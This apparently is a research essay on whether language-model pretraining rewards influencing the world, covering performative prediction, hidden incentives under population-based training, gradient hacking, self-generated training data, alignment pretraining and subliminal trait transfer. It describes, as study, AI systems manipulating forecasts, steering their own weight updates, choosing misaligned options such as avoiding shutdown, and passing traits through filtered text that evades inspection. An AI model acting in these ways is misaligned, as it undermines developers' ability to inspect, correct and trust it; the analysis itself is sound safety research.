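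This is true of the network's predictions but not quite of its internal computations. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, later positions can read what the network computed at earlier ones. Training adjusts those earlier computations to lower the loss over the whole sequence, so a network may give up a little accuracy at one token to prepare something useful for the next sentence. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) discusses this effect and notes that developers could prevent it by blocking gradients in the attention layers.

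Base models do seem to look ahead in this way. In a comment on *Steering Behaviour*, a 2022 post by Evan R. Murphy and a co-author, gwern described informal tests of GPT-3. Each prompt described a zoo animal and ended just before the word "a" or "an". GPT-3 was more likely to write "a" when the description fitted a tiger, but the split was almost even, 55 to 45, when it fitted an orangutan. To choose the article, the model apparently had to infer the noun that would follow. One of the post's authors replied that inferring "orangutan" still serves the immediate prediction, because it helps the model predict "an".

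A network can therefore compute information about the future without being trained to influence it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this "consequence-blind". Training optimizes accuracy over the whole sequence, but the model's actions don't affect the training data. The post adds that this assumption fails when developers train models on AI-generated text.

### The argument in symbols

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $z$ for a piece of training data and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on it. If the data come from a fixed distribution $D$, gradient descent follows

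$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

which is the average of the gradients on individual pieces of data. Now suppose the model's predictions affect what data arrive. The distribution becomes $D(\theta)$, and $q_\theta(z)$ is the probability of receiving $z$ when the weights are $\theta$. The full derivative of the expected loss then has two parts:

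$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{accuracy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{influence term}}$$

The accuracy term describes how to predict better on the data that arrived, and the influence term describes how to make data arrive that is easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent calculates only the accuracy term. With a fixed corpus, this omission changes nothing, because $q$ doesn't depend on $\theta$ and the influence term is therefore zero. If a run has an accidental opening, the influence term might not be zero, but the update still omits it.

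A training program is unlikely to start calculating the influence term by accident. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents an algorithm for estimating it. The algorithm records how the data changed as the model changed, and its general form needs at least as many earlier versions of the model as the model has parameters. For the largest K2 model, it would need at least 375 billion versions, but pretraining took only 450,000 steps.

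This work belongs to a field that began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality nobody could refute from that data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is scored on the data it would bring about.

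Repeated retraining searches for a stable model, whereas a system that exploited its influence would search for an optimal one. The two are the same if the data don't react to the model, but otherwise they can differ greatly, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a system announces a probability $p$ that some event will happen, and people react so that the true probability becomes

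$$q = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

If the system announces 0.9, the event happens with probability 0.74. Retraining on the outcomes moves the forecast to 0.74, which lowers the true probability to 0.644, and that becomes the next forecast. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.502. At 0.5 the forecast and the true probability agree, so retraining no longer changes the forecast, and the expected log loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

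A system that took its influence into account would minimize

$$-(0.2 + 0.6p)\ln p - (0.8 - 0.6p)\ln(1-p)$$

This has two solutions, near 0.84 and 0.16, with the same loss, about 0.665. The table shows the upper half of the range; the lower half mirrors it.

| Forecast | True probability | Expected loss | Ordinary update | Update that includes influence |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | None | None |
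| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.689 | Down | Up |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.665 | Down | Almost none |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.729 | Down | Down |

At a forecast of 0.6, the accuracy term of the derivative is about 0.17 and the influence term is about -0.24. Training moves against the gradient, so the ordinary update, which uses only the accuracy term, lowers the forecast, while an update with both terms would raise it. The stable forecast of 0.5 is a local maximum of the loss, so a small move in either direction would reduce the loss. Retraining still returns the forecast to 0.5 because it treats each batch of outcomes as given.

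The manipulative forecast of 0.84 is also inaccurate, since the event then happens only 70% of the time. The system loses about 0.055 nats through this inaccuracy but gains about 0.083 nats because the event is easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson study this kind of system, which maximizes its score while its forecasts can influence the outcome, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A fixed point is a forecast that still matches the system's beliefs after it has made the forecast, like 0.5 here. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, they connect fixed points to training that ignores the forecast's own effect, as ordinary training does.

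Not every feedback loop settles. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data don't react too strongly to the model. A large neural network's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to language models. Izzo and colleagues give a simple case in which retraining jumps between two extreme values forever.

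A consequence-blind learner can therefore still affect the world. In the example, retraining moved the true probability from 0.74 to 0.5, although the process did not optimize for that change. Such a learner also doesn't favor outcomes that are easier to predict. Suppose any forecast above 0.5 gives an event a probability of 0.7, and any lower forecast gives it a probability of 0.05. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.05 would both be accurate, but the loss is 0.611 at 0.7 and only 0.199 at 0.05. A system that starts at 0.8 will still settle at 0.7, despite the higher loss.

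### Could looking ahead produce manipulation by mistake?

Byrnes later doubted the backward-looking argument because of an idea in his post on manipulative predictions: a system might manipulate as a side effect of looking ahead. To fill in a blank, a system might predict several ways the text could continue and choose the most coherent one. In the solar-cell example, the system is next given articles about whichever material it names. If articles on pyrite are confusing and articles on hematite are clear, the hematite continuation may be more coherent, so the system fills in "hematite".

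The commenter interstice replied that this is an error of probability. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 possible articles, and "hematite" a probability of 0.4, spread evenly over only ten. Each hematite article then has a probability of 0.04, and each pyrite article 0.0006, but the pyrite articles together still add up to 0.6. A system that searches for the most likely complete article would answer "hematite", while a system that predicts the next token correctly would give "pyrite" its full 0.6.

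Byrnes conceded that the reasoning in his example was illogical, but thought a practical system might still reason that way, as people sometimes do. If a system thinks $x$ is likely and $y$ is unlikely, and then learns that $x$ causes $y$, it should usually raise its estimate of $y$, but it might lower its estimate of $x$ instead. The prediction would then depend partly on its expected consequences, although nobody had rewarded the system for causing anything.

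The same could happen with the plea for help. Its opening words are an unlikely continuation of a news story, but the zeros that follow would be easy to predict, so the whole story might score well. interstice answered that the plea lowers accuracy at the point where the system makes it, so gradient descent discourages it along with any high-level idea that leads to it. Byrnes agreed that training doesn't reward manipulation as such. But he claimed that looking for patterns everywhere, including in the system's own processing, and guessing the wider context of a passage are each useful on their own. In his view, a system with these habits could produce a plea without being trained to.

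interstice has the better of this argument for situations that occur often in training. If the mistake lowered the probability of "pyrite" from 0.6 to 0.3, it would cost about 0.19 nats on average every time, and gradient descent would correct it. A commenter under *Steering Behaviour* made the general point: when a model minimizes a proper loss (one that honest probabilities minimize), greedy prediction and look-ahead prediction give the same answer. Byrnes's worry remains for rare situations that training hardly ever tests, such as a passage so confusing that the network has no good ordinary continuation. interstice said this kind of manipulation didn't seem to occur in the systems of the time, and Byrnes invited readers to test it on transformer models.

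### Selection outside gradient descent

In many training setups, people or programs choose which copies of a network to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that these choices can reward influence that the gradient ignores. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own future data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner would do better by causing it but wouldn't learn to.

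In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step and so easier to predict. The overestimate adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. Learners that used only ordinary stochastic gradient descent almost never overestimated in this way.

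Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and scores them after a set number of steps. It then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this loop, many learners began to exploit the shift, although the loss hadn't changed. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and the effect appeared only when the population was large and scoring was frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an outlier that exploits the shift by chance, which the outer loop then copies.

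In a second test, each agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by 0.5 at the current step and lowered it by 1 at the next. The agents learned only from their immediate reward, so they should have defected, and they almost always did when trained without an outer loop. When population-based training was used as the outer loop, the agents often cooperated with their future selves instead.

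Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely removed the effect, because a different learner then received the benefit of each action. But when there were only ten learners and they were scored after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that recommendations change what users like and which users stay. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Moving learners between environments didn't help here.

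Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although it learned only from immediate rewards. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned. But the experimenters had to choose special starting conditions, and without them the agent always learned to defect. Pretraining doesn't reward actions, so the failure that led to cooperation has no obvious counterpart there.

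### Do real pretraining runs select hard enough?

Population-based training selects strongly because it repeatedly copies weights within one run. A laboratory's search for good settings usually doesn't copy weights. Engineers might compare 100 small trial runs and use the best learning rate for the large run, but the large run starts with new weights, so it wouldn't inherit a manipulative habit a small network had learned.

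Restarts after loss spikes do select between sets of weights, but few restarts happen. Even if each of the 40 rollbacks in the largest K2 run had been a free choice among 100 checkpoints, all 40 choices together would carry at most about 266 bits of information. Gradient descent learned from 33.6 million tokens at every step.

How staff choose between branches of a training run matters more than how many times they choose. If two branches train on the same fixed documents, a branch that has influenced somebody doesn't get easier data, so its loss is no lower. It could benefit only if its influence made staff more likely to keep it, for instance because they liked a sample from its checkpoint. This would be selection for influence, but it would shape a model only if some branches were reliably better at winning people over and staff chose between them on that basis many times.

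The worked forecast shows how weak such a signal can be. The manipulative forecast of 0.84 improves the average loss by 0.028, but the loss on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.74. An outer loop would need to compare roughly 2,800 independent events before the advantage exceeded twice its standard error. Each forecaster would also need its own audience. If everyone reacted to one system's forecast of 0.84, the true probability would be 0.70 for every forecaster, and a rival that announced 0.70 would score better.

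Pretraining could therefore select for influence in principle, but this looks very unlikely in present runs. It would become a serious concern if a developer trained hundreds of copies on live data and repeatedly copied the ones that performed best.

### Learned goals and imitated characters

A model can also influence people even if training didn't select for influence. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text by people who persuade, plan and deceive. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus points out that a consequence-blind model can still predict agents that seek power, such as humans. A manipulative passage in a sample may therefore come from the prompt and the corpus, even if the model has no tendency to manipulate its evaluators.

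A goal of the model's own would be more worrying because it could persist across prompts. Training might produce one if the network learned to predict text by running an internal search towards some objective, which is called mesa-optimization. Wheaton thinks pretraining is very unlikely to lead to long-term goals. A model would gain from cooperating with training only if it cared about what happens after the rest of pretraining and much of fine-tuning. A slightly longer-term goal wouldn't give the model a reason to cooperate, but it would compete with accurate prediction, so gradient descent should remove it.

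He also argues that pretraining is unlikely to give a model situational awareness, because most web text contains no information about the model's situation, and knowing that it is in training doesn't help a network predict that text. This argument is weaker than his argument about goals, because modern corpora include text written by language models, and a network that knows how models write should predict that text better. But a network can know about language models without concluding that the document it is predicting is part of its own training, and an ordinary document gives little evidence for that conclusion.

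There seems to be little public evidence on whether purely pretrained models draw this conclusion or pursue goals of their own. The incidents of 2026 involved agents that had received further training.

*Steering Behaviour* reports an early experiment on the related question of whether models trade present accuracy for later accuracy. It used more than 1,000 prompts that told a model to choose A or B with equal probability, where one option was harmless and the other contained abuse or misinformation. A model that looked ahead might avoid the letter that led to the harmful text. Base GPT-3 models gave the two letters nearly equal probability on average. Three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, steered away from the harmful option.

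The result fits the view that pretraining alone doesn't teach steering, but it is inconclusive. A model might avoid the letter A because offensive words appear next to it in the prompt, not because of the tokens that would follow. The prompts also combined about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates, so they were far from 1,000 independent tests.

The authors also suggested a more direct test for base models. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in a corpus, and in one case it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". An accurate model should give the symbol a probability of about 0.01% after "this". A model that gave it a much higher probability might be steering towards text that is easy to predict. Suitable cases would be hard to find in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

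*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post whose author co-wrote the hidden-incentives paper, proposes another approach but reports no results. Researchers would fine-tune a pretrained model on the prisoner's dilemma test, rewarding only its immediate payoff, and see whether it cooperated with its future self anyway. The author expects pretraining to produce a consequence-blind model and would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that something had gone wrong. But a model might cooperate because it was imitating a far-sighted character, or it might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. A commenter saw imitation as a central obstacle, and the author suggested running the test in an invented language, far from anything the model could imitate.

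Some researchers also worry about gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately steers its own weight updates, for example to protect a goal that training would otherwise remove. Under teacher forcing, a model can't choose its next document, so it could steer its updates only through how it computes its predictions. This would be hard to sustain, because gradient descent also adjusts the weights responsible for the steering. Even successful gradient hacking would change only the weights, so it wouldn't break causal isolation during the run, though it could make the finished model more dangerous.

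## Runs that depart from a fixed corpus, and weights that leave afterwards

The argument that next-token training doesn't reward influence is simplest when the model's predictions can't change the text it trains on. The K2 runs came close to this, since models of different sizes trained on the same batches at every step. But in some published pretraining methods, the data is chosen based on the model's own losses, and in others the model writes text as part of its training.

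### Data chosen by the model's own losses

A pretraining corpus usually combines several domains, such as encyclopedia articles, code and medical papers, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. *DoReMi* (2023), for example, uses small proxy models to find good proportions before the large model trains. These proportions then stay fixed during training, so the large model's predictions have no effect on its data.

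Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, let the proportions change during the run. Their method treats each domain like a slot machine with an unknown payout. The payout is the model's current loss on that domain, because a high loss suggests that the model still has a lot to learn there. The loop has four steps:

1. A program picks a domain at random, using the current probabilities, and takes a small batch from it.
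2. The network scores the batch, and the loss updates the weights as usual.
3. The program divides the same loss by the domain's probability, to compensate for domains it rarely picks, and adds the result to a running average $\hat{R}_i$ for that domain.
4. The running averages determine the probabilities for the next step.

With $K$ domains and an exploration rate $\varepsilon$ that shrinks over the run, the new probability of domain $i$ is roughly

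$$\pi_i = (1 - K\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon \hat{R}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon \hat{R}_j}} + \varepsilon$$

Suppose there are 22 equally likely domains, as many as in the experiment, and the run has reached step 10,000, where $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0037. The loss is 3 on one domain and 2 on all the others. The running average is about 66 for the harder domain and 44 for each of the others, so the harder domain's probability rises from 4.5% to 4.9%. If the network's loss on that domain also drops to 2, the probability falls back.

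A different network would therefore have received different text, so the premise that inputs don't depend on outputs is false for this run. The change is small at each step, but it is deliberate and happens continuously, unlike a restart after a loss spike. The experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Most domains' shares had settled by about step 40,000 of 100,000, but the share of GitHub code kept falling until the end.

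This loop gives the model almost nothing to exploit. The loop can only choose among documents that the developers have already collected, and it chooses more of the kinds that the model predicts badly. If one domain contained only zeros, like the easy files in Byrnes's examples, a network that predicted them well would see them less often. It could keep seeing them often only by predicting them badly, which would cancel the benefit of easy data. The gradient also omits any effect of the weights on the choice of data, as the earlier formula for data that depend on the weights showed. No person or outside system receives anything from the loop, so the run can still be causally isolated.

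Many online methods interfere less with the data. According to the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), changing the proportions within every batch is awkward, so developers more commonly sample the domains uniformly and change the weight on each one's loss. LARE, a recent example that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Data Schedule*, makes each domain's weight proportional to one over the square root of its recent loss, then rescales the weights to average 1.

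In one test with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, the mathematics weight averaged 2.3 times the knowledge weight. By the square-root rule, the loss on knowledge text must have been about five times the loss on mathematics. The text and its order stayed the same, and only the size of each domain's contribution to the update depended on the model's predictions. The premise about inputs therefore still holds, but Byrnes's description of a predictor that developers completely specify in advance isn't quite accurate.

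Developers have a practical reason to adopt such methods. After 240 billion tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with LARE scored 17 percentage points higher on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K than one trained with plain mixing. The run was small, since the largest K2 model trained on about 60 times as many tokens.

### Text from earlier models

Language models now write synthetic training data and filter pretraining corpora, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Synthetic data is already common in large-scale training. For example, about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 data were synthetic.

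Training on model-written text creates a loop between generations of models. Model A writes text, people put the text in a corpus, and model B trains on it. The text is as fixed as any web page during B's run, so the first premise holds for B.

For A, though, the same process is an outbound channel, because A's output has reached another system and changed it. This doesn't break the isolation of A's own pretraining if A wrote the text after its training had finished. But if a half-trained checkpoint wrote or filtered documents for the rest of its own run, the first premise would fail.

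Developers may also compare several generator models and keep the one whose text produces the best successor, which selects a model for its effect on another model. This selection is weak because each comparison requires a training run, and it favours useful text unless the benchmarks miss something.

### Objectives that make the model write

Runs depart most clearly from a fixed corpus when the model generates text inside the training step. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning problem. Given the beginning of a stored document, the model writes eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction of what comes next. A prediction gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

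For example, if the document continues with "Paris, on the Seine", the answer "Paris" scores 1 and "Lyon" scores 0, regardless of the reasoning. Training then makes the chains of reasoning that scored 1 more likely. With 256 contexts per batch, the model writes 2,048 responses at each step, or about two million over the 1,000 steps of the main experiment.

The experiment started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training, so despite its name, it didn't pretrain a model from scratch. It trained the model on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a smaller model predicted easily. On the easiest of three test sets, the trained model predicted the next token correctly 45.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model when it predicted without reasoning.

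NVIDIA's version is closer to ordinary pretraining. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have a base model write a short thought before it predicts a token. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the token that really came next,

$$r = \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the network gives this token after reading its own thought, and $p_0$ is the probability from a slowly updated average of the same network, which predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about -0.69. The gradient then changes only how likely the model is to write each token of the thought.

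A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0 on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks after RLP on 1 billion tokens of input, compared with 30.9 after ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who present RLP as a final phase of pretraining, also tested a 12-billion-parameter model.

These objectives remove two of the reassurances that teacher forcing provides. The model receives its own output as input, so its reasoning can extend over more than one forward pass. The update also depends on what an output leads to, because each token of a thought gets credit for the prediction that follows it.

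But a thought is rewarded only for how well it helps the model predict one stored passage. Being able to persuade an engineer doesn't raise its reward, because the correct token was in the file before the model wrote anything. The program computes the reward by comparing two strings or calculating a second set of probabilities, so it doesn't need to execute the thought, send it to a tool or show it to anyone. The text stays inside the training loop unless the laboratory adds one of these steps.

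Researchers do read some of these outputs. Dong and colleagues printed part of a reasoning chain in their paper and counted keywords in 200 responses. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) inspected a similar model's reasoning chains and found that they had shrunk to a few repetitive templates. Researchers have good reason to look, because a rising reward doesn't show whether the reasoning is good. Once they do, the premise that nobody reads the outputs is false, just as it is for evaluation samples.

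The same researchers give a reason to doubt that these objectives will soon replace ordinary pretraining. They tried two such methods on a 30-billion-parameter base model after some initial reasoning training, and compared them with supervised training on a mixture of worked solutions and long reasoning examples. All the models then went through the same final reinforcement learning stage. The model trained on the supervised mixture averaged 67.4 on six competition mathematics benchmarks, while the models trained with the two methods averaged 64.2 and 63.6. Each of the two methods also used more than 60 times as many GPU hours as supervised training on the same solutions. This comparison covers only mathematics text and starts from a pretrained model, so it doesn't rule out gains elsewhere.

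The amount of computation is probably the main obstacle at full scale. A single 100-token thought at every position of the largest K2 model's data would require sampling about 1.5 quadrillion tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues avoided this by choosing one token per document at random.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) proposes a related method using reasoning tasks with checkable answers in place of corpus text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in removing the boundary between training stages. Its system has one trainer and one data buffer. A generator loads a recent copy of the model's weights, attempts problems and adds its answers to the buffer, which also contains ordinary corpus text. Wrong answers get a training weight of zero. Correct ones get a weight of one divided by the success rate, so if two of eight attempts succeed,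 each of those two counts four times as much as an ordinary text.

In some runs, the model trains on text it wrote earlier in the same run, so its inputs clearly depend on its outputs. In the fullest test of this approach, Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on a 20-billion-token corpus, at first using only corpus text and later adding the model's own answers to reasoning puzzles. An automatic checker can grade the answers, so the run could still be isolated from the outside world. But if the problems involved running code or searching the web, the same trainer would combine static text with the riskiest kind of reinforcement learning, and a rule that exempted "pretraining" would be hard to apply.

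All these experiments are small compared with a frontier run. They show that the methods work at some scale, but how widely laboratories use them is publicly unknown because leading companies publish too few details of their pretraining. The largest runs with good public documentation still use ordinary next-token prediction on data that developers prepared beforehand.

### What the weights carry out of the run

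Even a perfectly sealed run produces weights that its developers intend to take outside. The isolation argument makes an exception for them, but anything that pretraining puts in them can affect the world once people use the model.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence that pretraining content shapes later behaviour. The paper compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents. The models differed in the material about AI in their training data. One had the unfiltered data. For another, a blocklist removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the web text. The other two had the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

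The researchers asked each model what it would do, as an AI assistant, in thousands of situations with two options. The misaligned option usually offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations. They deliberately generated none for another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks.

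| Data about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The first column alone would be weak evidence, because the model had seen about 2,800 documents on each situation and might have learned the answers. The held-back questions are a better test, and the good examples had just as strong an effect on them. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, which disappeared on the held-back questions.

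All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good examples remained less misaligned than the unfiltered model. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. After post-training, the model with bad examples was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one, possibly because post-training can more easily target behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

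Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base training achieved most of the benefit of adding ten times as many throughout training. A small amount of text added late in a run can therefore have a lasting effect on the finished model.

The models were small, they chose between two written options, and each condition had only one training run. Tice and colleagues say the results measure propensities rather than the ability to carry anything out. They didn't test the reinforcement learning that laboratories now use heavily. But the study shows that a tendency can begin in pretraining without affecting anything outside the run, and still influence what the model does after release.

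### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers chose the documents in that experiment for what they said about AI. Text can also carry a trait that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a clear account of the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as cats.
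2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A "student" model, usually a copy of the same base model, trains on the numbers without seeing the prompt.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues thought a trait could pass from teacher to student only if both started from the same model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two networks begin with the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait. They found no transfer between models that began with different weights.

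Later experiments suggest that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models. When both models in a pair began from the same starting model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in probability was 35 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different data order, only 19% of students did, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few of these pairs showed much larger gains, up to 61 points.

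Other tests found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that an ability can pass between copies of one model. A student became 16.8 points more accurate at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. But a student from a different model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

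Researchers also disagree about which training conditions produce subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues partly confirmed this. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, and one with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. But full training did transfer the preference when Feng and colleagues used far more unique sequences, and Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed transfer with full training. The claim that subliminal learning is only an artifact therefore looks too strong.

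These experiments all fine-tuned an existing model, so they are indirect evidence about synthetic text in a new pretraining run. Such a run usually begins with fresh random weights, which makes transfer from the model that generated the text weak. But a pretraining corpus can contain trillions of synthetic tokens, and more unique data strengthened the effect in the experiments. The risk is greater when a laboratory continues to pretrain an old base model on text from a model descended from it, because the two share a starting point.

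In that case, a trait could still pass to the next model even if a filter removed every mention of it. A model could influence its successor through text that developers had checked and considered harmless. This could happen without the model planning it, and neither model's training loop would look unusual.

### A period for inspection

If a pretraining run is isolated, its developers have a period when the model exists but has not yet affected anything outside. They can use this time to test the weights, compare them with earlier models and decide whether to continue. They don't get this period with an agent that acts on live systems while it trains. Isolation only delays the model's effects, though, and does not remove any dangerous tendencies the model acquires in training.

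Subliminal learning experiments show how easily an inspection can miss what a model has learned or will pass on. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt to train one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Feng and colleagues found students that gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked for one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in ordinary answers such as short stories. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that how strongly a teacher expressed a preference didn't fully determine how much of it a student acquired, so testing a model's behaviour may not reveal what its text will pass on.

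Developers can do some of this inspection by scoring stored answers. But to find out what the model would do over a long task, they have to let it write and act, which brings back the risks of evaluating a checkpoint.
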